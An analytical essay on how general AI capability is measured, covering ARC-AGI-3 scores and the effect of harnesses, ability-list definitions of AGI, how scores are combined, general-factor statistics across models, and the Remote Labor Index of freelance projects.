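ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of those two models playing. The most common problem was that a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, but it never inferred that it should aim the bucket and then dip it. Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

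Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. Completing one level of a new game is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the game's rules.

Scores then rose quickly:

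| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
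| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's overall results list one score per model without stating the harness. The score listed for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the run in OpenAI's harness, so the later scores near 100% may also come from the developers' own harnesses.

### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference between the 62.7% and 99.9% scores to the harness. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in the model's memory.

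This made more difference than how hard the model was set to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. The 99.9% run in OpenAI's harness also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run in the standard harness.

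OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared that with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement in eight weeks.

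The 99.9% score isn't necessarily inflated. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, but under the standard harness the model loses its earlier thinking except for what it writes down. OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the conditions in which people played. According to TNW, it also uses documented features available to any developer, so it isn't a set of tricks for these games. It does not fit either of ARC Prize's two kinds of overfitting.

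ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard harness, and now publishes both results. The standard result compares models under equal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory system its developer built for it.

Harnesses also make past scores harder to interpret. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If Nvidia did not tune the harness to these games, the model, released in July, already had most of the necessary ability, and its low score reflected how it stored what it had learned.

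### High on version 2, low on version 3

If the ARC-AGI tests all measured one general ability to learn, a model that did well on one should do fairly well on the next. Many do not:

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
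| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only 2 points apart on version 2, which uses secret grid puzzles, but 70 points apart on version 3, which uses secret grid games. GPT-5.6 beat Sonnet 5.5 on version 2 and did far worse on version 3. A high score on the puzzles was therefore a poor guide to performance on the games, although the same organization designed both to test how well a system adapts to something new.

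One explanation is that these models had practised so many grid puzzles that version 2 had stopped testing adaptation. Another is that version 3 requires additional abilities. A puzzle shows all its evidence at once, but in a game the player has to look for evidence, remember it over hundreds of moves and guess the goal. A model could be good at working out rules and still fail at these other tasks. The scoring also widens the gap, because a system that completes every level but takes four times as many actions as a human scores only about 6%. The harness may also explain some of the differences.

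These explanations are compatible, and we cannot tell them apart from the scores. Either way, success on version 2 could support only a much narrower claim than "this model can solve new reasoning problems".

### Three readings of the high scores

The near-perfect scores on version 3 raise the same problem. They could reflect a broad ability to learn, mastery of one format, or preparation on similar tasks.

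How Astra played is part of the case for broad learning. ARC Prize found that it wrote compact notes in a notation it made up, recording where objects were, which controls moved them, and what it planned to do next. At maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system trying moves at random or replaying stored solutions to other games would not play this efficiently. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

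However, a system trained on a huge number of similar games might play in much the same way. It would have learned that these games tend to contain things like movable blocks, switches and patterns to copy, and could save many actions by testing for these first.

There is no direct evidence of whether any company did this for version 3. For earlier versions, the direct evidence is Chollet's statement about o3 and the Gemini 3 colour code. ARC Prize aims to report on systems that had no special preparation, but it tests them through the companies' servers and cannot see what the systems were trained on. Companies had a motive because they advertise their scores, and they could have used the 25 public games as examples to imitate.

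The timing fits either account. Models that mistook the games for Tetris in spring had probably not practised on many games like these. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models scoring above 97%, which could be because all three had started to prepare for the test or because general progress had helped them all overcome the same obstacle. The low scores of smaller models are slight evidence that preparation alone is not enough. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days after Sonnet 5.5, and it scored 2.82%. But small models may benefit less from such training, or Anthropic may not have given it to Haiku.

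Results on other tests are mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra came first among 268 models on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which covers knowledge, code and text comprehension, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6. A large improvement in general learning ability should probably have raised both scores, although better learning might not show up on an index based on what a model already knows.

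Whatever the companies trained on, the scores support the most cautious reading, which is that the systems have mastered one format. All the games are deterministic and use the same grid and controls, and people can finish each in about 20 minutes. Of the readings of "this system can learn new games" in the first section, the scores support the one about new games with the same controls and format. Even for that reading, the sample is small. If GPT-6.2 succeeded at all 55 semi-private games, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate, and that bound holds only for games from the same studio and only if success at one game is independent of success at another.

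Changing the format of the games would help show whether a model has learned to explore, guess rules and test them, or has mostly learned what ARC-AGI-3 games are like. If it has learned those skills, it should still do well on games with moving pictures, random events or a different kind of control, perhaps with a modest drop. Otherwise, it should do much worse.

### ARC Prize's limits and Chollet's forecast

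ARC Prize sees Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games are narrow in scope and format, have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and said the key question was how robustly it can model new situations. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

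Chollet was more struck by the speed. According to Pixel Magazine, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. As recently as January, he and his colleagues had written that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations belonged to "the realm of science fiction". His change of mind carries some weight because he has often been sceptical of high benchmark scores, but it concerns the pace of progress and does not settle what Astra can do outside the test.

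ARC Prize openly designs a harder test whenever models pass the current one, which critics could call moving the goalposts. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, passing any one test does not establish AGI, because a single type of task that people find easy and AI systems cannot do would show that it has not arrived.

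Because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI systems can't, its games are not a representative sample of new tasks. The best models' score of 0.5% in March meant that ARC Prize had found a weakness, not that the models failed at 99.5% of everything unfamiliar. The score of 100% in November means that this weakness has gone, at least for models with a suitable harness, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

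### AI GameStore: sampling the games people make

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) start from a population of tasks instead of a known weakness. They propose testing AI systems on the "Multiverse of Human Games", all the games that people could invent and enjoy, with each game weighted by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. This weighting avoids a problem with Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives most of its weight to short programs, including many games that nobody would want to play.

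The argument for games is that people design them as small versions of real activities. Across all games, players have to plan, remember, predict how objects move, and guess what other people are thinking. A system that could learn any game as well as a typical person would therefore need most of the abilities that people use in life. This is plausible for many abilities, but unlike much of life, games are designed to be learnable and fun, and they usually give the player a clear score. A system could be excellent at games and still be poor at deciding what is worth doing without a score to guide it.

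The sample is far smaller than the Multiverse. It began with the top 100 games in five categories from Apple's app stores in 15 countries, and the top 500 independent games on Steam, a computer game store. Ying and colleagues kept popular, highly rated games. A language model then chose those that people could play within a few minutes, that a program could score, and that, unlike poker, needed no special knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simplified versions of the 100 that remained, and people tested and corrected them. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the sample covers only a restricted part of the Multiverse, mainly casual games that people learn quickly.

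For comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played for the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next actions, so a two-minute game often took a model 20 minutes or more. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8% of the human median. Differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

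That average combines two groups of games. On 30% to 40% of them, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others, they scored 10% to 30% of that median, and on a few easy ones they beat the typical person.

The average also depends on how the calculation treats near-zero scores. Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which a single zero would reduce to zero, so they raised every score below 1% to 1%. Suppose a model gets almost nothing on 35 of 100 games and 25% on the other 65. With the 1% minimum, its geometric mean is 1^0.35 × 25^0.65, or about 8%. If its scores on the 35 games were 0.1% and the minimum were also 0.1%, the geometric mean would be under 4%. An ordinary average would be about 17%. People were far ahead by any of these calculations, but "8% of human performance" is less exact than it seems.

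Slow reactions probably do not explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing matters little. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules, and their scores were lower the more abilities a game required at once.

The tests have different strengths:

| | ARC-AGI-3 | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the games | Designers trying to be original | Popular games, rebuilt in simpler form |
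| What the player is told | Nothing about the rules or goal | A description of the game |
| Timing | Turn-based | Often real-time, with pauses for AI |
| Human comparison | Actions taken by people who finished | Median score after two minutes |

AI GameStore is better evidence about range, at least within casual games, because its games come from many developers and countries. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because human judges rated the adapted games' rules as very similar to the originals' (86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games), and a model trained on the internet has probably read about many of the originals. The games also involve little discovery, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a player has to work out hidden rules.

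To add novelty, Ying and colleagues asked two students to play 30 of the games and invent a new rule for each, which a language model then programmed. In one variant, a cat that used to stay on its platform can now chase the mouse anywhere but has a limited field of view. Such variants could show how much a model relies on familiarity, as Wu and colleagues' altered tasks did, but the published results do not include them.

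The seven models all date from 2025, before the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so their scores don't show what current AI can do. Running GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 on the 90 games that Ying and colleagues kept private would be a useful check on the high ARC-AGI-3 scores. Those games differ from ARC-AGI-3's in graphics and controls, and many require timing. If the newer models came close to typical players, mastery of ARC-AGI-3's format would not be enough to explain their success.

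## Lists of abilities and whether scores rise together

Instead of sampling games, a tester can list the mental abilities that a general system should have and test each one. The verdict then depends on which abilities are on the list and how the tester combines the scores. Other researchers use existing scores to check whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on most others. If they do, the tests may all draw on a single general ability.

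### Breadth and performance

The best-known scale is Levels of AGI, the scheme from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that classes a system as narrow or general. It separately gives the system's performance one of five levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
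- Virtuoso: as good as the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Stockfish, a chess program, is superhuman but narrow. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary of the scheme, Morris and colleagues considered the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI".

A general system is given a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so it can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. But the scale does not list the tasks, so two people using different lists could give the same system different levels.

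Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five degrees of generality run from a system with one specialty to one that covers the full range of human tasks. Their scale can describe a system that is broad but not fully general, though the system's rating still depends on how people divide tasks into domains. A coding assistant looks broader if web design, databases and security count as three domains than if they all count as programming.

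Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten mental faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They compare AI systems with people on each faculty. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a public hackathon to build the tests.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

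*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory, which most major IQ tests now follow, puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

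Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
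| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, and none came from long-term memory. The tests of memory storage include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier that day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide this weakness by giving a model a very long input, which is expensive and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This is a reasonable criticism of a claim about the model alone, but a claim about a complete product also covers the memory software that the customer uses. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the choice of memory system can change a score enormously.

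The ability to learn an unfamiliar task has little effect on the total score. One part of the reasoning score, called adaptation, uses a card-sorting test in which the person or system has to work out a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 requires something similar. Adaptation counts for one point out of 100, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Induction, finding the rule behind a pattern, counts for four more, so a system could score 95 without being able to do either.

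The definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a score for a 2025 model and is weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

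### What goes on the list

If a definition takes its list of abilities from an established theory, the people proposing it can't easily change the list when they dislike a result. Aguilera Briones credits the psychological definitions with this advantage, but notes that their users still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine the scores.

People who make these lists also choose which abilities to leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a system's sensors or limbs. If they had added six physical abilities to their ten at equal weight, and GPT-5 had scored zero on all six, its total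 would have been 36% instead of 57%.

Splitting or merging abilities also changes the total. The 16-ability version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have received 61%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to rate generality, but it has only five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a language model would score much lower on its scale. Leaving out sensing and movement makes sense for a claim about thinking, but not for a claim that a system can do any job.

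The pass mark is also stricter than the definition suggests. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which takes more than a college degree. Many educated adults would probably score below 100%, so a system could be more capable than they are across the whole list and still not qualify as AGI.

### How adding up the scores decides the verdict

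Suppose system X scores 70% on all ten abilities, while system Y scores 100% on seven and zero on the other three.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 70% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | 70% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 70% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

The best method depends on what the scores are for. If each task needs only one ability, and the tasks are spread evenly over all ten, the average is a fair summary, and Y would do seven tenths of the tasks perfectly. If every task needs all ten abilities, Y can do none of the tasks, and the lowest score is more informative. Most work is somewhere in between. X is not necessarily more useful than Y, because a system that is mediocre at everything might never finish a demanding job.

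Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average rewards specialists and that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. He recalculated GPT-5's score from an earlier version of the results, in which its total was 58%. The geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, was zero. His preferred measure averages the results over a range of such methods and gives 24%.

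The 16% depends heavily on the number Fourati substituted for a zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero, so he replaced that score with one millionth. If he had used 1%, the result would have been about 39%, and with one billionth it would have been about 8%. The geometric mean in this case mostly measures memory storage. Fourati also considers a system that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on that ability. Its geometric mean is about 55%, although its ordinary average is only three points higher than GPT-5's.

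Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is close to what versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2 (about 10% and 18%). This is weak evidence, because the two measures use unrelated scales. Models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not mean they have 90% of human abilities.

Reynolds's first objection to adding up scores in this way is that the units may not be comparable. Five extra points in law may be a larger or smaller improvement than five in mathematics, even if both tests run from 0 to 100. Giving each ability equal weight does not fix this. Speed and reasoning each make up a tenth of the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, but speed contributed nothing to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while reasoning contributed seven points.

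Reynolds's second objection is that strength in one ability may not make up for failure in another. In his law firm example, a high score in mathematics does not fix a memo that cites a case nobody can find. He accepts a sum of scores as a general description, but not as the basis for a decision in which some failures are unacceptable.

Using the lowest score answers the second objection but not the first, because finding the weakest ability still means comparing scores in different units. The safest option is to publish the score for every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

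### What a general factor is

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explains much of the pattern.

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI. If the models that are good at mathematics are also good at law, coding and reading, then one number per model is enough to predict all its test scores accurately. That number is then a general factor, and its strength is the share of the differences between models' scores (the variance) that it accounts for.

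If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are k tests, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, the share is (1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4, or about 92%. With no correlation, it is still 25%, because there are only four tests. Shares from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

Findings about whether scores rise together also depend on the statistical method. Some studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. That variance includes noise specific to each benchmark, whereas a common-factor model counts only the variance that benchmarks share, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about measurement error.

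### Evidence from language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had also expected a layer of broad abilities beneath it, as in people, but their planned statistical model produced impossible values, including negative variances.

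Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of abilities from correlations among people's test scores. Scores may correlate differently among AI systems, so AI abilities may not divide up the way human ones do. Reynolds notes that the list can still help testers avoid leaving out whole areas.

Reynolds calls the 591 models only "nominally distinct". Models that share a base or training data are not independent cases, and neither are tasks from the same family.

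Later studies also found strong general factors:

- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though as many as three were stronger than chance would produce.
- In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component took 79.4%.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains. One factor took 81.5%, and it still took 76.8% after the researchers removed the part that reasoning ability could explain.

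The tendency of scores to rise together is weaker across single tasks than across whole benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) found that the first component explained 50.5% of the variance across tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, another programming test. In BigCodeBench, only the first two components stayed the same when the researchers changed the set of models.

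In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores. The figures for AI are higher, but a sample that includes both tiny, weak models and the best ones will produce high correlations on almost any tests. The higher figures therefore don't show that AI systems are more general than people.

### Did the general factor weaken?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used published scores for 39 models to examine how the pattern changed over time. He grouped the models by release date and calculated the share of the first component on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

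| Models released | Number of models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared with this group, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

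He warns that four models and four benchmarks are too few to confirm this. The 64% is also close to what chance can produce. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20, and it would do so more often with four models. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how strong the general factor is or whether it has declined.

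The evidence is somewhat better when Krakauer adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The share fell from 92% for models from the year to March 2024 to 77% for models from the next six months, with seven models in each group. He attributes the fall to companies taking different approaches and specializing.

Another possible explanation is that the models were nearing the top of the tests, where scores bunch together and random differences matter more. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. Suppose each of five test scores is a model's general ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the correlation between tests is 100/109, and the first component accounts for 93% of the variance. If the standard deviation of ability shrinks to 4 points, the correlation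 is 16/25 and the first component's share drops to 71%, even though the models have not specialized at all.

Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability off against another. After he removed the general component from the five benchmarks, the average correlation between the remainders was −0.24. But removing that component from these benchmarks would produce a correlation close to this whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks count about equally in the general component, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones on others. When five remainders sum to zero and vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4.

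Correlations stayed positive between competition mathematics and science questions, and between school mathematics and coding. This suggests some groups of related abilities beneath the general factor.

### Are the best systems the most general?

A strong general factor in a group of systems does not show that the best systems have the most even abilities. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, studied this using data from a 2015 competition for programs that play video games they have not seen before. The data covered 23 programs and 245 tasks, with each task being one of five levels in one of 49 games.

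The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and about 58% of the pairs were positively correlated. Different programs were good at different games. The correlations were not clearly higher among the better programs, and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the best ones were not really general-purpose game players. They had won a general game-playing competition partly by doing very well on some of the games.

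He treats generality and ability as separate questions, as he and his colleagues did in their 2021 metric. Under this approach, even a program that fails at everything counts as perfectly general.

He also tested Spearman's long-disputed finding that test scores are less closely related among people of normal ability (an average correlation of 0.47) than among people of low ability (0.78). The game-playing programs did not show this effect. One explanation for the effect in people is that able people rely more on specialized skills. Another, from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, is that able groups vary less in overall ability, so a general factor has less to explain. This is similar to the bunching problem in Krakauer's data.

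The study is small and old, and most of its programs were search methods, so it is weak evidence about today's language models. But it shows that a high average across many tasks can come from a collection of specialized abilities.

### One index for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra came first, assumes that one number can summarize each model. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

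expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model with 10 more points of capability should score about 73%.

This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. One model might have taken only easy tests from 2023 and another only hard ones from 2026, but other models that took some of both can link them. The index helps track progress when old tests become too easy.

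Like any average, a single capability score cannot show whether a model is much better at some tasks than others. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. If half of them test programming and mathematics, it will largely measure skill at those.

Neither an index nor a factor analysis can detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test's correlation with other tests is undefined. Hernández-Orallo had to add tiny random amounts to his data because every program had failed some of the tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, and a study of a hundred models like them could find a very strong general factor without revealing the gap. The share of variance that a general factor explains measures how consistently models rank against each other across tests, not whether they can do a wide range of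 tasks.

### Rising together is not transfer

The word "general" in "general factor" can also suggest that an improvement in one ability will spread to the others. Correlations between models don't show this. Suppose three companies each train a model on equal amounts of law and mathematics, and skill in each subject depends only on training in that subject:

| Model | Training units in law | Training units in mathematics | Law score | Mathematics score |
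|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Large | 40 | 40 | 70% | 70% |

The correlation between the two scores is perfect, and a single factor explains all the variance. But if the first company gives its small model another 30 units of law training, the law score rises to 70% and the mathematics score stays at 30%. The scores rose together only because larger models had more training in both subjects.

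Something like this probably explains part of the pattern in real models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies showing that many AI capabilities correlate closely with the computing power used in a model's original training. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text, that newer ones tend to be better at everything, and that companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

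He tested the effect of time by subtracting the score expected for a model's release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some of the pattern but not most of it. This does not rule out an effect of size, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

A strong general factor is still useful for prediction. If a new model does very well on ten benchmarks, we can reasonably expect it to do well on an eleventh of the same kind, whatever makes the scores rise together. The prediction is less reliable for a new kind of test. For example, some models did well on ARC-AGI-2 but badly on ARC-AGI-3.

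To find out whether one ability improves another, researchers have to change a model's training and measure the effect, as Huan and colleagues did with mathematics. In their experiment, whether everyday language skills improved or got worse depended on the training method. Researchers could not have predicted this from a correlation across hundreds of finished models.

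## How the same systems do across kinds of real work

Comparing many models shows whether their scores rise together. To see how far one model's ability extends, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the work. GPT-6 Astra has results on very different kinds:

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
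| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | not listed | 20.8% |

The first four rows come from OpenAI. The last comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives the same AutomationBench score for Astra as OpenAI does.

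These percentages aren't on a common scale, so they don't show that Astra is nearly five times better at mathematics than at freelance work. Each score depends on how hard the test is and what counts as success. OSWorld, for example, gives partial credit, so a system that finished 70% of every task would score 70%. If only fully completed tasks counted, it would score zero. A new version of a test can also change the score, as with OSWorld 2.1, where Anthropic lists Astra at 79.5%.

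Comparing two models on the same tests is safer, and it shows that which model is better depends on the work. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are almost level on the Remote Labor Index (20.8% and 21.3%), but Astra is 9 points ahead on a test of scientific research tasks and 10 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

Another option is to put many kinds of work into one format. *OmniaBench* (2026), by teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, has 1,431 tasks in 354 domains, all using simulated software tools. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 scored about 58% and 57% overall, and scores differed clearly between domains. Even in a shared format, some of those differences may arise because some domains have harder tasks.

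People sometimes credit one model with another's work. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived with Astra's release. Within days, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalized and verified it.

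### Which projects are in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added others from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects includes a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. One project was a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

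Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded those that require physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The final set covers 23 categories and includes a lot of video, 3D modelling and graphic design.

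Excluding writing probably lowered the scores considerably. Suppose writing had made up a fifth of the projects and AI could do 80% of it. The best score in October 2025 would then have been 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 18%, instead of 2.5%. Excluding tutoring, customer service and project management may have raised the scores, if AI is worse at work that involves dealing with people.

### How people judge the projects

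Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' later checks are better evidence. They reviewed every pass and re-examined AI work from 50 randomly chosen projects, finding none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, more than twice the best score at the time.

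The makers later tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems were bad at.

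### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. Those projects were worth less than average, so Manus earned only 1.2% of the total value. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached a pass rate of 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

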